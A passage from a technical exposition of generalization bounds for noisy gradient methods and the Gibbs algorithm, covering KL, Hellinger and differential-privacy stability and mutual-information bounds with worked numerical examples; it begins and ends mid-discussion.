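The proof so far requires noise levels fixed in advance, but the shape of the loss changes during training. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (Partohaghighi, 2026) lets the noise at each step depend on earlier parameters, batches and gradients. For instance, the noise could follow the running averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimiser uses to scale its steps. Given the earlier steps, the noise is still Gaussian with a known covariance, so the single-step calculation still works.

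The shape of the noise now depends on the training data, so it can itself reveal information. The observer's forecast must also assume a noise shape, and any mismatch adds to the KL divergence. If the real variance is $r$ times the forecast variance, the mismatch adds $\frac12(r-1-\log r)$ nats for each parameter at each step. At $r = 1.1$ this is only 0.0023 nats, but for a model with a million parameters it comes to 2,345 nats per step. With 50,000 examples and a loss between 0 and 1, the bound becomes uninformative after 43 steps.

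Partohaghighi avoids the mismatch penalty when the observer can reproduce the noise shape exactly, for example by computing it from public data or from the noisy path so far. Adaptive noise therefore helps only if its shape is available without the training set, or if the improvement outweighs the penalty.

### Moving the output as well as blurring it

In *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) began with a failure of Wang and Mao's earlier bound. When they trained an image classifier with smaller batches, its generalization gap fell but the bound rose. The bound's penalty followed the gap to some extent, but its information term rose.

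Their solution is to shift the output before adding noise. The shift $\Gamma$ can depend on everything in the run, including the training set, and the analyst can choose it separately for each run. If the starting point is fixed and the added noise has total variance $v$, a simplified form of their bound is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert W-\mathbb{E}W+\Gamma\rVert^2}{nv}}+\text{penalty for the shift and the noise}.$$

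The information term now depends on how far the shifted outputs spread around their average. Suppose the loss depends on only one of two parameters, and the other varies widely between training sets. A shift can return the second parameter to its average without changing the loss, which removes that parameter's contribution to the information term. The bound is therefore small when outputs from different training sets differ mainly in flat directions. Noise of equal strength in every direction cannot produce this reduction.

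The shift can also make the bound circular. If $\Gamma=\mathbb{E}W-W$, every run ends at the same point $\mathbb{E}W$, so the information is zero and the noise can be arbitrarily small. Since $\mathbb{E}W$ does not depend on $S$, its expected gap is zero. The remaining penalty is exactly the expected gap of $W$, which makes the bound tight but uninformative.

Peng and colleagues control the size of the shift with a parameter $\lambda$, and the shift approaches this extreme as $\lambda$ grows. Their bound follows the measured gap closely at $\lambda=10^9$, but the information term contributes almost nothing to it there. They acknowledge that the bound is then mainly the penalty, which they estimate using gradients on held-out data. Someone with held-out data could estimate the gap directly, so the close agreement is weak evidence that information explains the gap.

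A less extreme shift gives a useful theorem for convex losses. For each example $Z_i$, Peng and colleagues move the output to its average given all the other examples, $\mathbb{E}[W\mid S^{\setminus i}]$. This point contains no further information about $Z_i$, so only the penalty remains. If the loss changes by at most $\Lambda\lVert w-w'\rVert$ between two hypotheses, the expected gap is at most

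$$\frac{2\Lambda}n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}\big\lVert W-\mathbb{E}[W\mid S^{\setminus i}]\big\rVert.$$

This measures how far one example moves the output, so stability bounds apply. For gradient descent, the resulting bound is twice the one that Bassily and colleagues proved directly from uniform stability. With suitable steps, it therefore also gives an excess risk of order $1/\sqrt n$. For some convex problems, earlier information bounds with independent Gaussian noise cannot fall below a constant, however large $n$ is.

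## Stability of noisy training and bounds that do not grow with training time

The information bounds for SGLD add up what each noisy step reveals about the training data. Noise also makes training stable in the original sense, because the outputs on two neighbouring training sets have nearly the same distribution. Comparing these distributions directly gives smaller bounds. Under further assumptions, the bounds stop growing with training time.

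### Comparing output distributions

Gradient descent on a non-convex loss can be unstable. If the parameters lie close to a ridge between two valleys, swapping one training example can send the run into the other valley, far from where it would have ended. With enough noise, the probability of entering each valley is almost the same for both training sets. Mou, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization Bounds of SGLD for Non-convex Learning*, therefore compared the distributions of the final parameters from the two training sets instead of the parameters themselves.

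Let $p$ and $p'$ be the distributions of the parameters after training on neighbouring sets $S$ and $S'$. The squared Hellinger distance between them is

$$H(p,p')=\frac12\int\big(\sqrt p-\sqrt{p'}\big)^2.$$

$H$ is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they do not overlap. For a loss between 0 and $M$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the expected loss at any test point differs by at most $M\sqrt{2H}$ between the two runs. A bound on $H$ therefore bounds $\gamma$ for the loss averaged over the algorithm's random numbers.

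Applying the same function to both outputs never increases $H$, even if the function moves nearby points far apart. A gradient step on a shared example is such a function, so it cannot increase $H$. In the analysis of Hardt and colleagues, by contrast, a shared step could multiply the distance between two runs by $1+\eta\nu$, so the step sizes had to shrink to order $1/t$.

Consider Langevin dynamics on the full training set with very small steps, and let the time $t$ be the sum of the step sizes. If no gradient is longer than $\Lambda$, the average gradients on $S$ and $S'$ differ by at most $2\Lambda/n$. This difference pushes the distributions apart, while the noise blurs them together. Where $\log(p/p')$ has slope $a$, the two effects together raise $H$ at a rate of at most

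$$\frac14\Big(\frac{2\Lambda a}n-\frac{a^2}\beta\Big).$$

The expression is largest at $a=\beta\Lambda/n$, where it equals $\beta\Lambda^2/(4n^2)$. After time $t$, $H$ is therefore at most $\beta\Lambda^2t/(4n^2)$, and

$$\gamma\le\frac{M\Lambda}n\sqrt{\frac{\beta t}2}.$$

With $\beta=2$, $\Lambda=M=1$, $n=50{,}000$ and 10,000 steps of size 0.01, the bound is 0.0002, while the information bound of Pensia and colleagues is 0.022. For full-batch steps, the later bound of Negrea and colleagues also has order $1/n$, and it is smaller when the gradients differ by less than $2\Lambda$. But it limits only the expected gap, whereas a bound on $\gamma$ also gives high-probability guarantees for the gap averaged over the noise, with a logarithmic dependence on $1/\delta$.

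### One random example per step

The $1/n$ rate is harder to prove when each step uses a single random example. Suppose first that we know which example each step used. Each step uses the differing example with probability $1/n$, and when it does, $H$ rises by an amount of order $\beta\Lambda^2\eta$. On average, $H$ therefore rises by order $\beta\Lambda^2\eta/n$ per step, so the bound on $\gamma$ is of order $M\Lambda\sqrt{\beta t/n}$. Bounds that add up information have the same order when the observer knows the sequence of examples.

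Mou and colleagues improve this to order $1/n$ by not conditioning on which example is chosen. The distribution of the next parameters is then a mixture over all choices, and the mixtures for $S$ and $S'$ differ only in a component of weight $1/n$. For nearly equal distributions, KL divergence and squared Hellinger distance are proportional to the square of the difference, so both are of order $1/n^2$ here.

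For example, let the shared component be a standard Gaussian, and let the differing components have means 0.1 and −0.1, so the KL divergence between them is 0.02 nats. If we know which component produced each step, the average divergence is $0.02/n$, but the divergence between the full mixtures is only about $0.02/n^2$.

The resulting stability bound is of order

$$\frac Mn\Big(k_0+\Lambda\sqrt{\beta\sum_{k>k_0}\eta_k}\Big),$$

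where $k_0$ counts the early steps with $\eta_k\beta\Lambda^2>\log2$. In these steps a gradient can move the parameters far compared with the noise, so the mixture argument fails. The proof then uses only the fact that a step draws the differing example with probability $1/n$.

In the running example with $\beta=2$, the bound is about 0.0003 after 10,000 steps and 0.003 after a million, ignoring constants, whereas summing the information gives 0.22 after a million. This advantage depends on a high temperature, meaning a small $\beta$. At $\beta=n=50{,}000$, the mixture argument requires step sizes below $1.4\times10^{-5}$. With steps of 0.01, every step counts towards $k_0$, and the bound is uninformative after one pass over the data.

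The proof also requires each step to draw its example uniformly and independently of earlier steps, but practitioners usually shuffle the data and go through it in order, so earlier draws affect which examples remain. Because the proof tracks only the distribution of the current parameters, it covers the last iterate but not an average of iterates or the best of several checkpoints. The bound of Pensia and colleagues covers any function of the whole sequence of iterates.

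### The Gibbs algorithm

The stability bound still grows like $\sqrt t$. To see whether the gap must grow too, it helps to look at the limit of long training. With a suitable weight penalty, Langevin dynamics converges to the output distribution of the Gibbs algorithm,

$$G_\beta(w)=\frac{\pi(w)\,e^{-\beta L_S(w)}}{Z_\beta}.$$

Here $\pi$ is a prior distribution fixed before seeing the data, and $Z_\beta$ makes the probabilities sum to 1.

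Xu and Raginsky derived this algorithm by adding an information penalty to the training loss. The penalty is $1/\beta$ times the PAC-Bayes upper bound on $I(S;W)$, which allows a separate minimisation for each training set. For any output distribution $\rho$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\rho L_S(W)+\frac1\beta\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)=-\frac1\beta\log Z_\beta+\frac1\beta\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,G_\beta).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\rho$, and the second is zero only when $\rho=G_\beta$. The Gibbs algorithm is therefore the unique minimiser.

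Its stability follows from a short calculation. Let $G$ and $G'$ be its output distributions on neighbouring training sets, and let $d(w)=\ell(w,Z_i)-\ell(w,Z'_i)$. The two training losses differ by $d(w)/n$, so $\log(G/G')$ equals $-\beta d/n$ plus a constant. Adding the KL divergences in both directions cancels the constant:

$$\mathrm{KL}(G\|G')+\mathrm{KL}(G'\|G)=\frac\beta n\big(\mathbb{E}_{G'}d-\mathbb{E}_Gd\big).$$

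Let $V$ be the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that $G$ and $G'$ give to any event. Since $d$ lies between $-M$ and $M$, the right side is at most $2M\beta V/n$. Pinsker's inequality says that each divergence is at least $2V^2$, so the left side is at least $4V^2$. Hence $V\le M\beta/(2n)$, and the expected loss at any test point changes by at most $MV$:

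$$\gamma\le\frac{\beta M^2}{2n}.$$

For losses between 0 and 1, the expected gap is at most $\beta/(2n)$, regardless of the loss's shape or the number of parameters. With 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.005 at $\beta=100$. At $\beta=n$, the bound is 0.5, which is useless in two-class problems because random guessing already achieves an error rate of 0.5.

A high temperature raises the training loss. With a uniform prior on 1,000 hypotheses, the expected training loss exceeds the minimum by at most $\log(1{,}000)/\beta$, or 0.069 at $\beta=100$. The sum of this bound and the stability bound is smallest at $\beta\approx372$, where it limits the expected excess risk to 0.037. This is twice the bound for choosing the hypothesis with the lowest training loss, so the noise does not improve the guarantee for such a small class.

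### An exact formula for the gap

Aminian, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Gibbs Algorithm with Symmetrized KL information*, replaced the bound with an equality. Symmetrised information adds the KL divergence in the opposite direction to mutual information:

$$I_{\mathrm{sym}}(S;W)=\mathrm{KL}(P_{S,W}\|P_S\otimes P_W)+\mathrm{KL}(P_S\otimes P_W\|P_{S,W}).$$

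For the Gibbs algorithm, the logarithm of the ratio between these two distributions is $-\beta L_S(W)$, plus a term that depends only on $S$ and a term that depends only on $W$. The two distributions agree on $S$ alone and on $W$ alone, so the extra terms cancel when we add the divergences. What remains is $\beta$ times the difference between the average of $L_S(W)$ for an independent training set, which is the expected loss on fresh data, and its average for the real one. Therefore

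$$\mathbb{E}[L(W)-L_S(W)]=\frac{I_{\mathrm{sym}}(S;W)}\beta,$$

provided that the same loss appears in the algorithm and in the gap.

Combining the equality with the basic mutual-information bound again bounds the expected gap $g$ by $\beta/(2n)$. When $M=1$, the basic bound gives $I(S;W)\ge2ng^2$. Since $\beta g=I_{\mathrm{sym}}\ge I(S;W)$, we get $g\le\beta/(2n)$.

The formula remains useful even when the bound does not. Suppose the examples are Gaussian with variance 1, the loss is $(w-z)^2$, and the prior is wide enough to ignore. The Gibbs algorithm then returns the sample average plus Gaussian noise of variance $1/(2\beta)$. For $n=\beta=10{,}000$, the mutual information is 0.55 nats and the symmetrised information is 2 nats. Dividing the symmetrised information by $\beta$ gives a gap of $2/10{,}000=0.0002$. At $\beta=1{,}000{,}000$, the symmetrised information is 200 nats, and the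 gap is still 0.0002. The sample average without noise has the same gap, although both kinds of information are then infinite.

*Information-theoretic Characterizations of Generalization Error for the Gibbs Algorithm* (2022) studies this large-$\beta$ limit in general and proves that the expected gap is never negative. It also gives an exact formula for the gap in terms of neighbouring training sets. If $J$ is the average of $\mathrm{KL}(G\|G')+\mathrm{KL}(G'\|G)$ over training sets and replacements of one example, the calculation in the stability proof shows that the expected gap is $nJ/(2\beta)$. For the Gibbs algorithm, the expected gap therefore directly measures how much one example changes the output distribution.

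### How noise erases the difference between two runs

The Gibbs bound does not depend on training time, so the $\sqrt t$ growth must come partly from the proof. Suppose the loss is $(w-z)^2/2$, and we run full-batch Langevin dynamics on two training sets of 10,000 examples that differ by 1 in a single example. The gradients push the two runs in slightly different directions, but they also pull each run toward its own sample average, which the proof leaves out. At $\beta=100$, the outputs settle into two Gaussians with standard deviation 0.1 and means 0.0001 apart. The probability of any event then differs by at most 0.0004, however long training lasts. The formula with $\sqrt t$ gives 0.035 at $t=10{,}000$ and keeps rising.

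To capture this effect, a proof must show that the dynamics continually remove part of the existing difference. If they remove a fraction $c$ of $H$ per unit of time, then $H$ never exceeds $\beta\Lambda^2/(4cn^2)$, and the stability bound becomes

$$\gamma\le\frac{M\Lambda}n\sqrt{\frac\beta{2c}}.$$

For a non-convex loss, $c$ can be extremely small. Runs in different valleys become alike only after noise carries them over the barrier between the valleys, which typically takes a time that grows like $e^{\beta h}$, where $h$ is the barrier's height. At $\beta=100$ and $h=0.5$, this factor is $e^{50}$, or about $5\times10^{21}$.

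Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky (2017) obtained an early time-independent result by assuming that the loss is smooth and dissipative, which means that far from the origin its gradient always pulls the parameters back. They bounded the distance between the output distribution of SGLD and the Gibbs distribution, then used the stability of the Gibbs algorithm. According to Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics*, this method requires very long training and introduces an exponential dependence on the number of parameters.

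In *Time-independent Generalization Bounds for SGLD in Non-convex Settings*, Farghly and Rebeschini (2021) kept the assumptions of smoothness and dissipativity and proved a bound of order $1/\sqrt n$ that holds for all training times. In *Time-Independent Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD*, Futami and Fujisawa (2023) used mutual information to obtain a bound of the same order, without requiring the step size to shrink as training continues. The number of parameters affects the first bound through its constants and the second through the size of the gradients. Both bounds depend exponentially on $\beta$.

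For bounded losses with a weight penalty, Li, Luo and Qiao (2019), in *On Generalization Error Bounds of Noisy Gradient Methods for Non-Convex Learning*, proved a bound of order $1/n$ that holds at every time for continuous Langevin dynamics. This bound is similarly limited by a factor of $e^{4\beta C}$, where $C$ is the upper bound on the loss. With $C=1$ and $\beta=10$, the factor is about $2\times10^{17}$.

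A second bound by Mou and colleagues avoids the exponential factor. With a penalty $\frac\lambda2\lVert w\rVert^2$, it multiplies the contribution of a step taken at time $\tau$ by $e^{-\lambda(t-\tau)/2}$. The total is at most of order $\Lambda\sqrt{\beta/(\lambda n)}$, so the bound shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$. The proof compares the output distribution with a Gaussian prior that does not depend on the data, rather than with the output distribution of a second run. The noise and the penalty pull the parameters towards this prior, and the parameters do not have to cross any barrier to approach it.

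### A bound from the second law of thermodynamics

Harel and colleagues also compare the output with a fixed prior, but their bound does not involve gradients, smoothness or the number of parameters. They consider continuous Langevin dynamics whose starting point is drawn from the prior $\pi$ of the Gibbs distribution $G_\beta$. Let $W_t$ be the parameters at time $t$ and $p_t$ their distribution.

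The proof uses a general fact about random processes whose next move depends only on their current state. If two copies of the process start from different distributions and follow the same random rule, the KL divergence between them never increases. Start one copy from $\pi$ and the other from $G_\beta$. The dynamics leave $G_\beta$ unchanged, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t\|G_\beta)\le\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|G_\beta).$$

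When the stationary distribution is uniform, this inequality says that entropy never falls, which is the second law of thermodynamics.

The next step turns it into a statement about the distance from the prior. By the definition of $G_\beta$,

$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{KL}(p_t\|\pi)&=\mathrm{KL}(p_t\|G_\beta)-\beta\,\mathbb{E}L_S(W_t)-\log Z_\beta,\\\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|G_\beta)&=\beta\,\mathbb{E}L_S(W_0)+\log Z_\beta.\end{aligned}$$

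The term $\log Z_\beta$, which is usually impossible to compute, cancels when we combine the three relations:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t\|\pi)\le\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[L_S(W_0)-L_S(W_t)\big]\le\beta\,\mathbb{E}L_S(W_0).$$

The divergence from the prior is therefore at most $\beta$ times the fall in training loss. A PAC-Bayes inequality converts this into a bound on the gap. For an evaluation loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training set,

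$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(W_t)-L_S(W_t)\mid S\big]\le\sqrt{\frac{\beta\,\mathbb{E}L_S(W_0)+\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $L$ and $L_S$ on the left use the evaluation loss, such as the error rate, and $L_S(W_0)$ on the right uses the training loss, which can be different and need not have an upper limit. (This form needs a limit on the expected initial loss that does not depend on the data. Otherwise $\log(1/\delta)$ becomes $\log(2\sqrt n/\delta)$.)

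Covering every training time makes the bound weaker than the one for the Gibbs algorithm. With $n=10{,}000$, $\beta=100$, $\delta=0.05$ and an initial loss of 0.69, the bound is 0.060, compared with 0.005 for the Gibbs algorithm. Harel and colleagues also give a version for a single run, which replaces the average initial loss with its largest possible value. This version holds at a time fixed in advance, not at whichever moment has the largest gap. A longer run has more chances to pass through a hypothesis with a large gap, so a bound that covers all moments of a run together has to grow with the run's length.

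### What the bound assumes

The starting distribution must match the regularisation, so Gaussian starting weights with variance $v_0$ require a weight-decay term $w/(\beta v_0)$ in the dynamics. This decay is often weak. For example, its rate is 0.028 when $v_0=1/256$ and $\beta=9{,}000$. If the starting variance does not match, each parameter adds the same penalty as a mismatched noise variance does in Partohaghighi's analysis. With a million parameters, 50,000 examples and a starting variance 10% too large, this penalty alone makes the bound at least 0.15.

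The generalization gap can be large during training even if the start and end of training are both independent of the data. Suppose training starts at a fixed hypothesis, moves to the memorising rule, then to another fixed hypothesis, where it stays. On coin-flip labels, the gap is zero at the start and end but 1/2 in between. Harel and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring the stationary distribution to be a Gibbs distribution relative to $\pi$. In the example, the stationary distribution gives the starting point zero probability, so $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|G_\beta)$ would be infinite.

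The result holds for any process of this type with a known stationary distribution, but finite steps make it harder to apply to SGLD in practice. With finite steps, SGLD's stationary distribution differs from the Gibbs distribution $G_\beta$ and is hard to calculate. A Metropolis correction, which adds an accept-or-reject test after each step, restores the Gibbs distribution.

### How much noise a network tolerates

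If a two-class network initially gives both classes roughly equal probability, its logistic loss starts at about $\log2\approx0.69$. The bound is then below 0.5 only if $\beta$ is less than about $0.72n$. Harel and colleagues used SGLD to test whether networks could learn at such temperatures. The table shows their results for a network that sorts handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset into two groups.

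| $\beta/n$ | Training error | Test error | Bound on the gap | Training error plus bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 10.7% | 11.6% | 10.5% | 21.2% |
| 0.15 | 5.0% | 4.9% | 23.4% | 28.3% |
| 0.4 | 2.8% | 3.6% | 38.1% | 40.9% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 2.8% | 60.3% | 61.9% |
| no noise | 0.01% | 2.3% | above 100% | none |

The bound is closest to the test error at the highest temperature, where the network performs worst. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the noisiest run had a training error of 7.5% and a bound of 5.9% on the generalization gap. These add up to a limit of 13.4% on the error, and the test error was 10.3%. The runs used finite steps, so the figures illustrate the formula but are not proven guarantees for these networks.

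A PAC-Bayes inequality suited to small training errors gives tighter bounds from the same divergence. At $\beta=0.15n$ on MNIST, it lowers the upper bound on the error rate from 28% to about 22%.

Noise reduces the bound on the gap, but not necessarily the error on new data. On MNIST, the test error was lowest without noise. For linear regression with $d$ parameters, Harel and colleagues calculate that noise raises the training loss by about $d/(2\beta)$. Noise therefore hardly changes the loss if $\beta$ is much larger than $d$, and the bound is small if $\beta$ is much smaller than $n$. No $\beta$ meets both conditions when there are more parameters than examples. The MNIST network has about 365,000 weights, several times the number of training images, yet it learned at $\beta=0.15n$. Most directions in its parameter space must therefore have little effect on the loss.

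### Temperatures at which β exceeds n

At low temperatures, all bounds that depend only on $\beta/n$ fail because they are the same for real labels as for random ones, and a large network at low temperature can fit both. *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* (Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil, 2025) gives a bound for the Gibbs algorithm that can differ between real and random labels, because it uses the training loss at higher temperatures.

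Let $\bar L(b)$ be the average training loss of the Gibbs algorithm at inverse temperature $b$. The derivative of $-\log Z_b$ with respect to $b$ is exactly $\bar L(b)$, and $\log Z_0=0$, so

$$-\log Z_\beta=\int_0^\beta\bar L(b)\,db.$$

Substituting this into the KL divergence from the prior gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(G_\beta\|\pi)=\int_0^\beta\big(\bar L(b)-\bar L(\beta)\big)\,db.$$

On a graph of training loss against inverse temperature, this is the area between the curve and its final level. The curve never rises, because its slope is minus the variance of the training loss under the Gibbs distribution. Harel and colleagues replace this area with that of the whole rectangle, $\beta\bar L(0)$, which is much larger if the loss falls early.

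For example, suppose the training loss is quadratic in 100 parameters, with a Gaussian prior that gives $\bar L(b)=50/(b+100)$. With 10,000 examples and $\beta=100{,}000$, the rectangle is 50,000 nats, or 5 per example, which is too large to be useful. The area above the final level is 295 nats, or 0.03 per example. Doubling $\beta$ doubles the rectangle but adds only about 35 nats to the area.

A single hypothesis drawn from $G_\beta$ satisfies a similar bound. For a loss between 0 and 1, if the drawn hypothesis has zero training loss, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its expected loss is at most

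$$\frac{2\big(A+\log(2\sqrt n/\delta)\big)}n,\qquad A=\int_0^\beta\bar L(b)\,db.$$

With $A=345$, $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is 0.071. Random two-class labels cannot produce an area this small, because their true error rate is 1/2 and the bound would be false. A Gibbs algorithm that fits random labels perfectly must have an area of roughly $n\log2$ nats or more, so its training loss must fall slowly as $\beta$ rises. Maurer and colleagues conclude that small training errors at high temperature indicate good generalization at low temperature.

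For Langevin dynamics that start from the prior, the bound moves gradually from the rectangle to the area. Let $r_t=\mathrm{KL}(p_t\|G_\beta)/\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|G_\beta)$ be the fraction of the initial divergence that remains at time $t$. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t\|\pi)\le r_t\,\beta\bar L(0)+(1-r_t)\int_0^\beta\bar L(b)\,db.$$

By the second law, $r_t$ never increases. How fast it falls again depends on how quickly the dynamics converge, and convergence can become very slow as $\beta$ grows. The bound from Harel and colleagues does not require convergence, but it is useless at low temperatures. The smaller bound requires the dynamics to come close to the Gibbs distribution.

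Computing the area raises the same difficulty. Maurer and colleagues train at a series of increasing values of $\beta$ and approximate the area under the curve by a sum of rectangles. If each run sampled exactly from its Gibbs distribution, the sum would never underestimate the area, because the curve never rises. But real runs use finite steps, and the known convergence theorems are too weak to control the error. For the smallest network, with 392,500 parameters, these theorems would require steps of order $10^{-7}$ even with favourable constants.

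Maurer and colleagues therefore calibrate the area with a second series of runs on random labels. They find the smallest factor that makes the bound reach the known error rate of 1/2 on random labels, and multiply the area for the real labels by the same factor. With 8,000 examples, the factor was 0.77 for MNIST and 0.89 for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. The resulting bounds were close to the test error and exceeded it in every case they tried, with $\beta$ up to $8n$.

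The calibration has no general proof. It assumes that finite steps distort the divergence by the same factor for real and random labels, which Maurer and colleagues justify only for a linear model in the limit of large $\beta$. It also assumes that the PAC-Bayes inequality holds with equality on random labels. The inequality implies only that the true divergence on random labels is at least as large as the calibrated area, but a valid upper bound requires that divergence to be no larger than the area.

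## Where the definitions imply one another and where they come apart

The Gibbs algorithm is stable in several senses. At a high temperature, swapping one training example barely changes its expected loss, and its output carries little information about the training set. Both facts follow from KL stability. Many other algorithms are stable under one definition and completely unstable under another.

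### From differential privacy to mutual information

Differential privacy is a condition for publishing statistics about a dataset without exposing the people in it. A randomised algorithm satisfies it with parameter $\alpha$ if, for all neighbouring training sets $S$ and $S'$ and every set $E$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr(A(S)\in E)\le e^{\alpha}\Pr(A(S')\in E).$$

The Gibbs algorithm is an example. Swapping one training example changes the training loss of any hypothesis by at most $M/n$, and so changes its weight $e^{-\beta L_S(w)}$ by a factor of at most $e^{\beta M/n}$. The normalising constant changes by at most the same factor, which gives $\alpha=2\beta M/n$. With $\beta=100$, $M=1$ and $n=10{,}000$, $\alpha$ is 0.02, so changing one example makes any outcome at most about 2% more likely.

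KL stability limits the divergence between the same two output distributions:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{A(S)}\,\|\,P_{A(S')}\big)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for all neighbouring }S,S'.$$

Differential privacy implies it with $\varepsilon=\alpha^2/2$. Let $r$ be the ratio of an output's probability under $A(S)$ to its probability under $A(S')$. This ratio lies between $e^{-\alpha}$ and $e^{\alpha}$, and its average under $A(S')$ is 1. The divergence is the average of $r\log r$ under $A(S')$. Since $r\log r$ is convex, this average is largest when $r$ takes only its two extreme values, where it equals $\alpha\,(e^\alpha-1)/(e^\alpha+1)\le\alpha^2/2$. For the Gibbs algorithm above, $\varepsilon$ is therefore at most 0.0002.

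KL stability does not imply pure differential privacy. If an algorithm adds Gaussian noise of variance $v$ to a number, and swapping an example moves that number by $a$, the divergence is $a^2/(2v)$. But the ratio of the two densities is unbounded in the tails, so no $\alpha$ is large enough. Approximate differential privacy allows for this by adding a small constant to the right side of the definition, but it does not imply KL stability. An algorithm that publishes a random training example once in a million runs satisfies it with a constant of $10^{-6}$. The published example may be impossible under the neighbouring training set, which makes the divergence infinite.

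Feldman and Steinke prove that KL stability implies per-example mutual-information stability with the same $\varepsilon$. Fix all the examples except $Z_i$. The information that $W$ then carries about $Z_i$ is the average divergence between the output distribution for each value of $Z_i$ and the mean of those distributions. No other reference distribution gives a smaller average. Replacing the mean with the output distribution for one fixed value of $Z_i$ therefore cannot lower the average, and it leaves only divergences between neighbouring training sets, each at most $\varepsilon$. For independent examples, the chain-rule argument given earlier adds the last step:

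$$\alpha\text{-differential privacy}\;\Rightarrow\;\text{KL stability }\varepsilon=\tfrac{\alpha^2}2\;\Rightarrow\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nI(W;Z_i\mid S^{\setminus i})\le\varepsilon\;\Rightarrow\;I(S;W)\le n\varepsilon.$$

The proof requires only that the average divergence over the $n$ positions be small. Feldman and Steinke warn that this weaker condition is a poor definition of privacy, because an algorithm could satisfy it while protecting 9,999 of 10,000 people very well and exposing the last one. The condition is still enough to bound the generalization gap, which a single exposed example hardly affects.

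### Two routes to the same bound

KL stability bounds the expected gap in two ways. Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance between the outputs on neighbouring training sets to $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$. The expected loss at any test point then changes by at most

$$\gamma\le M\sqrt{\frac\varepsilon2},$$

and the expected gap is at most $\gamma$. Alternatively, substituting $I(S;W)\le n\varepsilon$ into the basic information bound $M\sqrt{I(S;W)/(2n)}$ gives $M\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$ again. For the Gibbs example both routes give 0.01, twice the result of the direct calculation.

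Pinsker's inequality also yields a value of $\gamma$, so the high-probability bounds for uniform stability apply to the gap averaged over the algorithm's random numbers. The mutual-information bound on the expected gap can be much smaller when $I(S;W)$ is far below $n\varepsilon$. Suppose an algorithm reports whether the number of heads among 10,000 fair coin flips is odd, and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Changing one flip reverses the correct answer, so $\varepsilon$ is 1.76 nats and the bound from Pinsker's inequality, $M\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$, is 0.94 for $M=1$. But $I(S;W)$ is 0.37 nats, so the expected gap is at most 0.0043.

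### Regularised regression: stable, with infinite information

Suppose inputs and labels are numbers between $-1$ and $1$, and an algorithm predicts $wx$. It chooses $w$ to minimise the average squared error plus $w^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w=\frac{\sum_ix_iy_i}{n+\sum_ix_i^2},$$

which always lies between $-1/2$ and $1/2$. Let $w'$ be the result after $(x',y')$ replaces $(x_i,y_i)$. Subtracting the two equations gives

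$$(w-w')\Big(n+\sum_jx_j^2\Big)=x_iy_i-x'y'-w'(x_i^2-x'^2).$$

The right side is at most 2.5 in absolute value, so $w$ changes by at most $2.5/n$. The squared error at a test point $(x,y)$ changes by $|w-w'|$ times $|x|\,|(w+w')x-2y|$, and this second factor is at most 3. So $\gamma\le7.5/n$, which is 0.00075 for 10,000 examples.

If the data have a continuous distribution, $I(S;W)$ is still infinite, for the same reason as for the sample average. The training set determines $w$ exactly, but each value of $w$ has probability zero because the labels would have to satisfy a linear equation. The per-example information is infinite by the same argument with the other examples held fixed, and the divergence between two different deterministic outputs is also infinite. Uniform stability therefore implies none of the information conditions.

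Gaussian noise makes the information finite, but its cost depends on the number of parameters $d$. Suppose swapping an example moves the output by at most $D$, and the algorithm adds noise of standard deviation $s$ to every parameter. Then $\varepsilon=D^2/(2s^2)$, and the bound on the gap of the noisy output is $MD/(2s)$. The noise vector has a length of about $s\sqrt d$, so it can change the training loss and the expected loss by up to $\Lambda s\sqrt d$ each. With the best choice of $s$, these terms add up to

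$$2\sqrt{M\Lambda D\sqrt d}.$$

For $D=1/n$, $M=\Lambda=1$ and $n=10{,}000$, this is 0.02 with one parameter and 2 with a hundred million. Uniform stability gives 0.0001 in both cases.

### The better of two classifiers: 0.69 nats, with no uniform stability

An algorithm that picks whichever of two classifiers makes fewer training errors has only two possible outputs, so its output contains at most $\log 2\approx0.69$ nats of information about the training data. With 10,000 examples, its expected generalization gap is therefore at most 0.0059.

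Its uniform stability under 0–1 loss is 1, as it is for every deterministic classifier whose errors depend on the training data. For example, if the training set repeats a single input on which the two classifiers disagree, with labels split as evenly as possible, changing one label can change which classifier the algorithm chooses. The two outputs are different and deterministic, so the algorithm is not KL stable either.

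The information bound can be close to exact in such cases. *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a convex problem. In its simplest form, each example $z$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, $w$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, and the loss is $-wz$. The training loss is lowest when $w$ equals the more common value of $z$ in the training data. With 10,001 examples, the expected gap is 0.0080 and the information bound is 0.0118, while $\gamma$ is 2, the largest change the loss permits.

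### A problem where gradient descent generalizes but the information bounds fail

The main result of Haghifam and colleagues points the other way. They study convex losses that change by at most $\Lambda\lVert w-w'\rVert$, on hypotheses of length at most $R$. Uniform stability shows that gradient descent with about $n^2$ small steps has an expected gap of order $\Lambda R/\sqrt n$, whatever the number of parameters. The corresponding information bounds are

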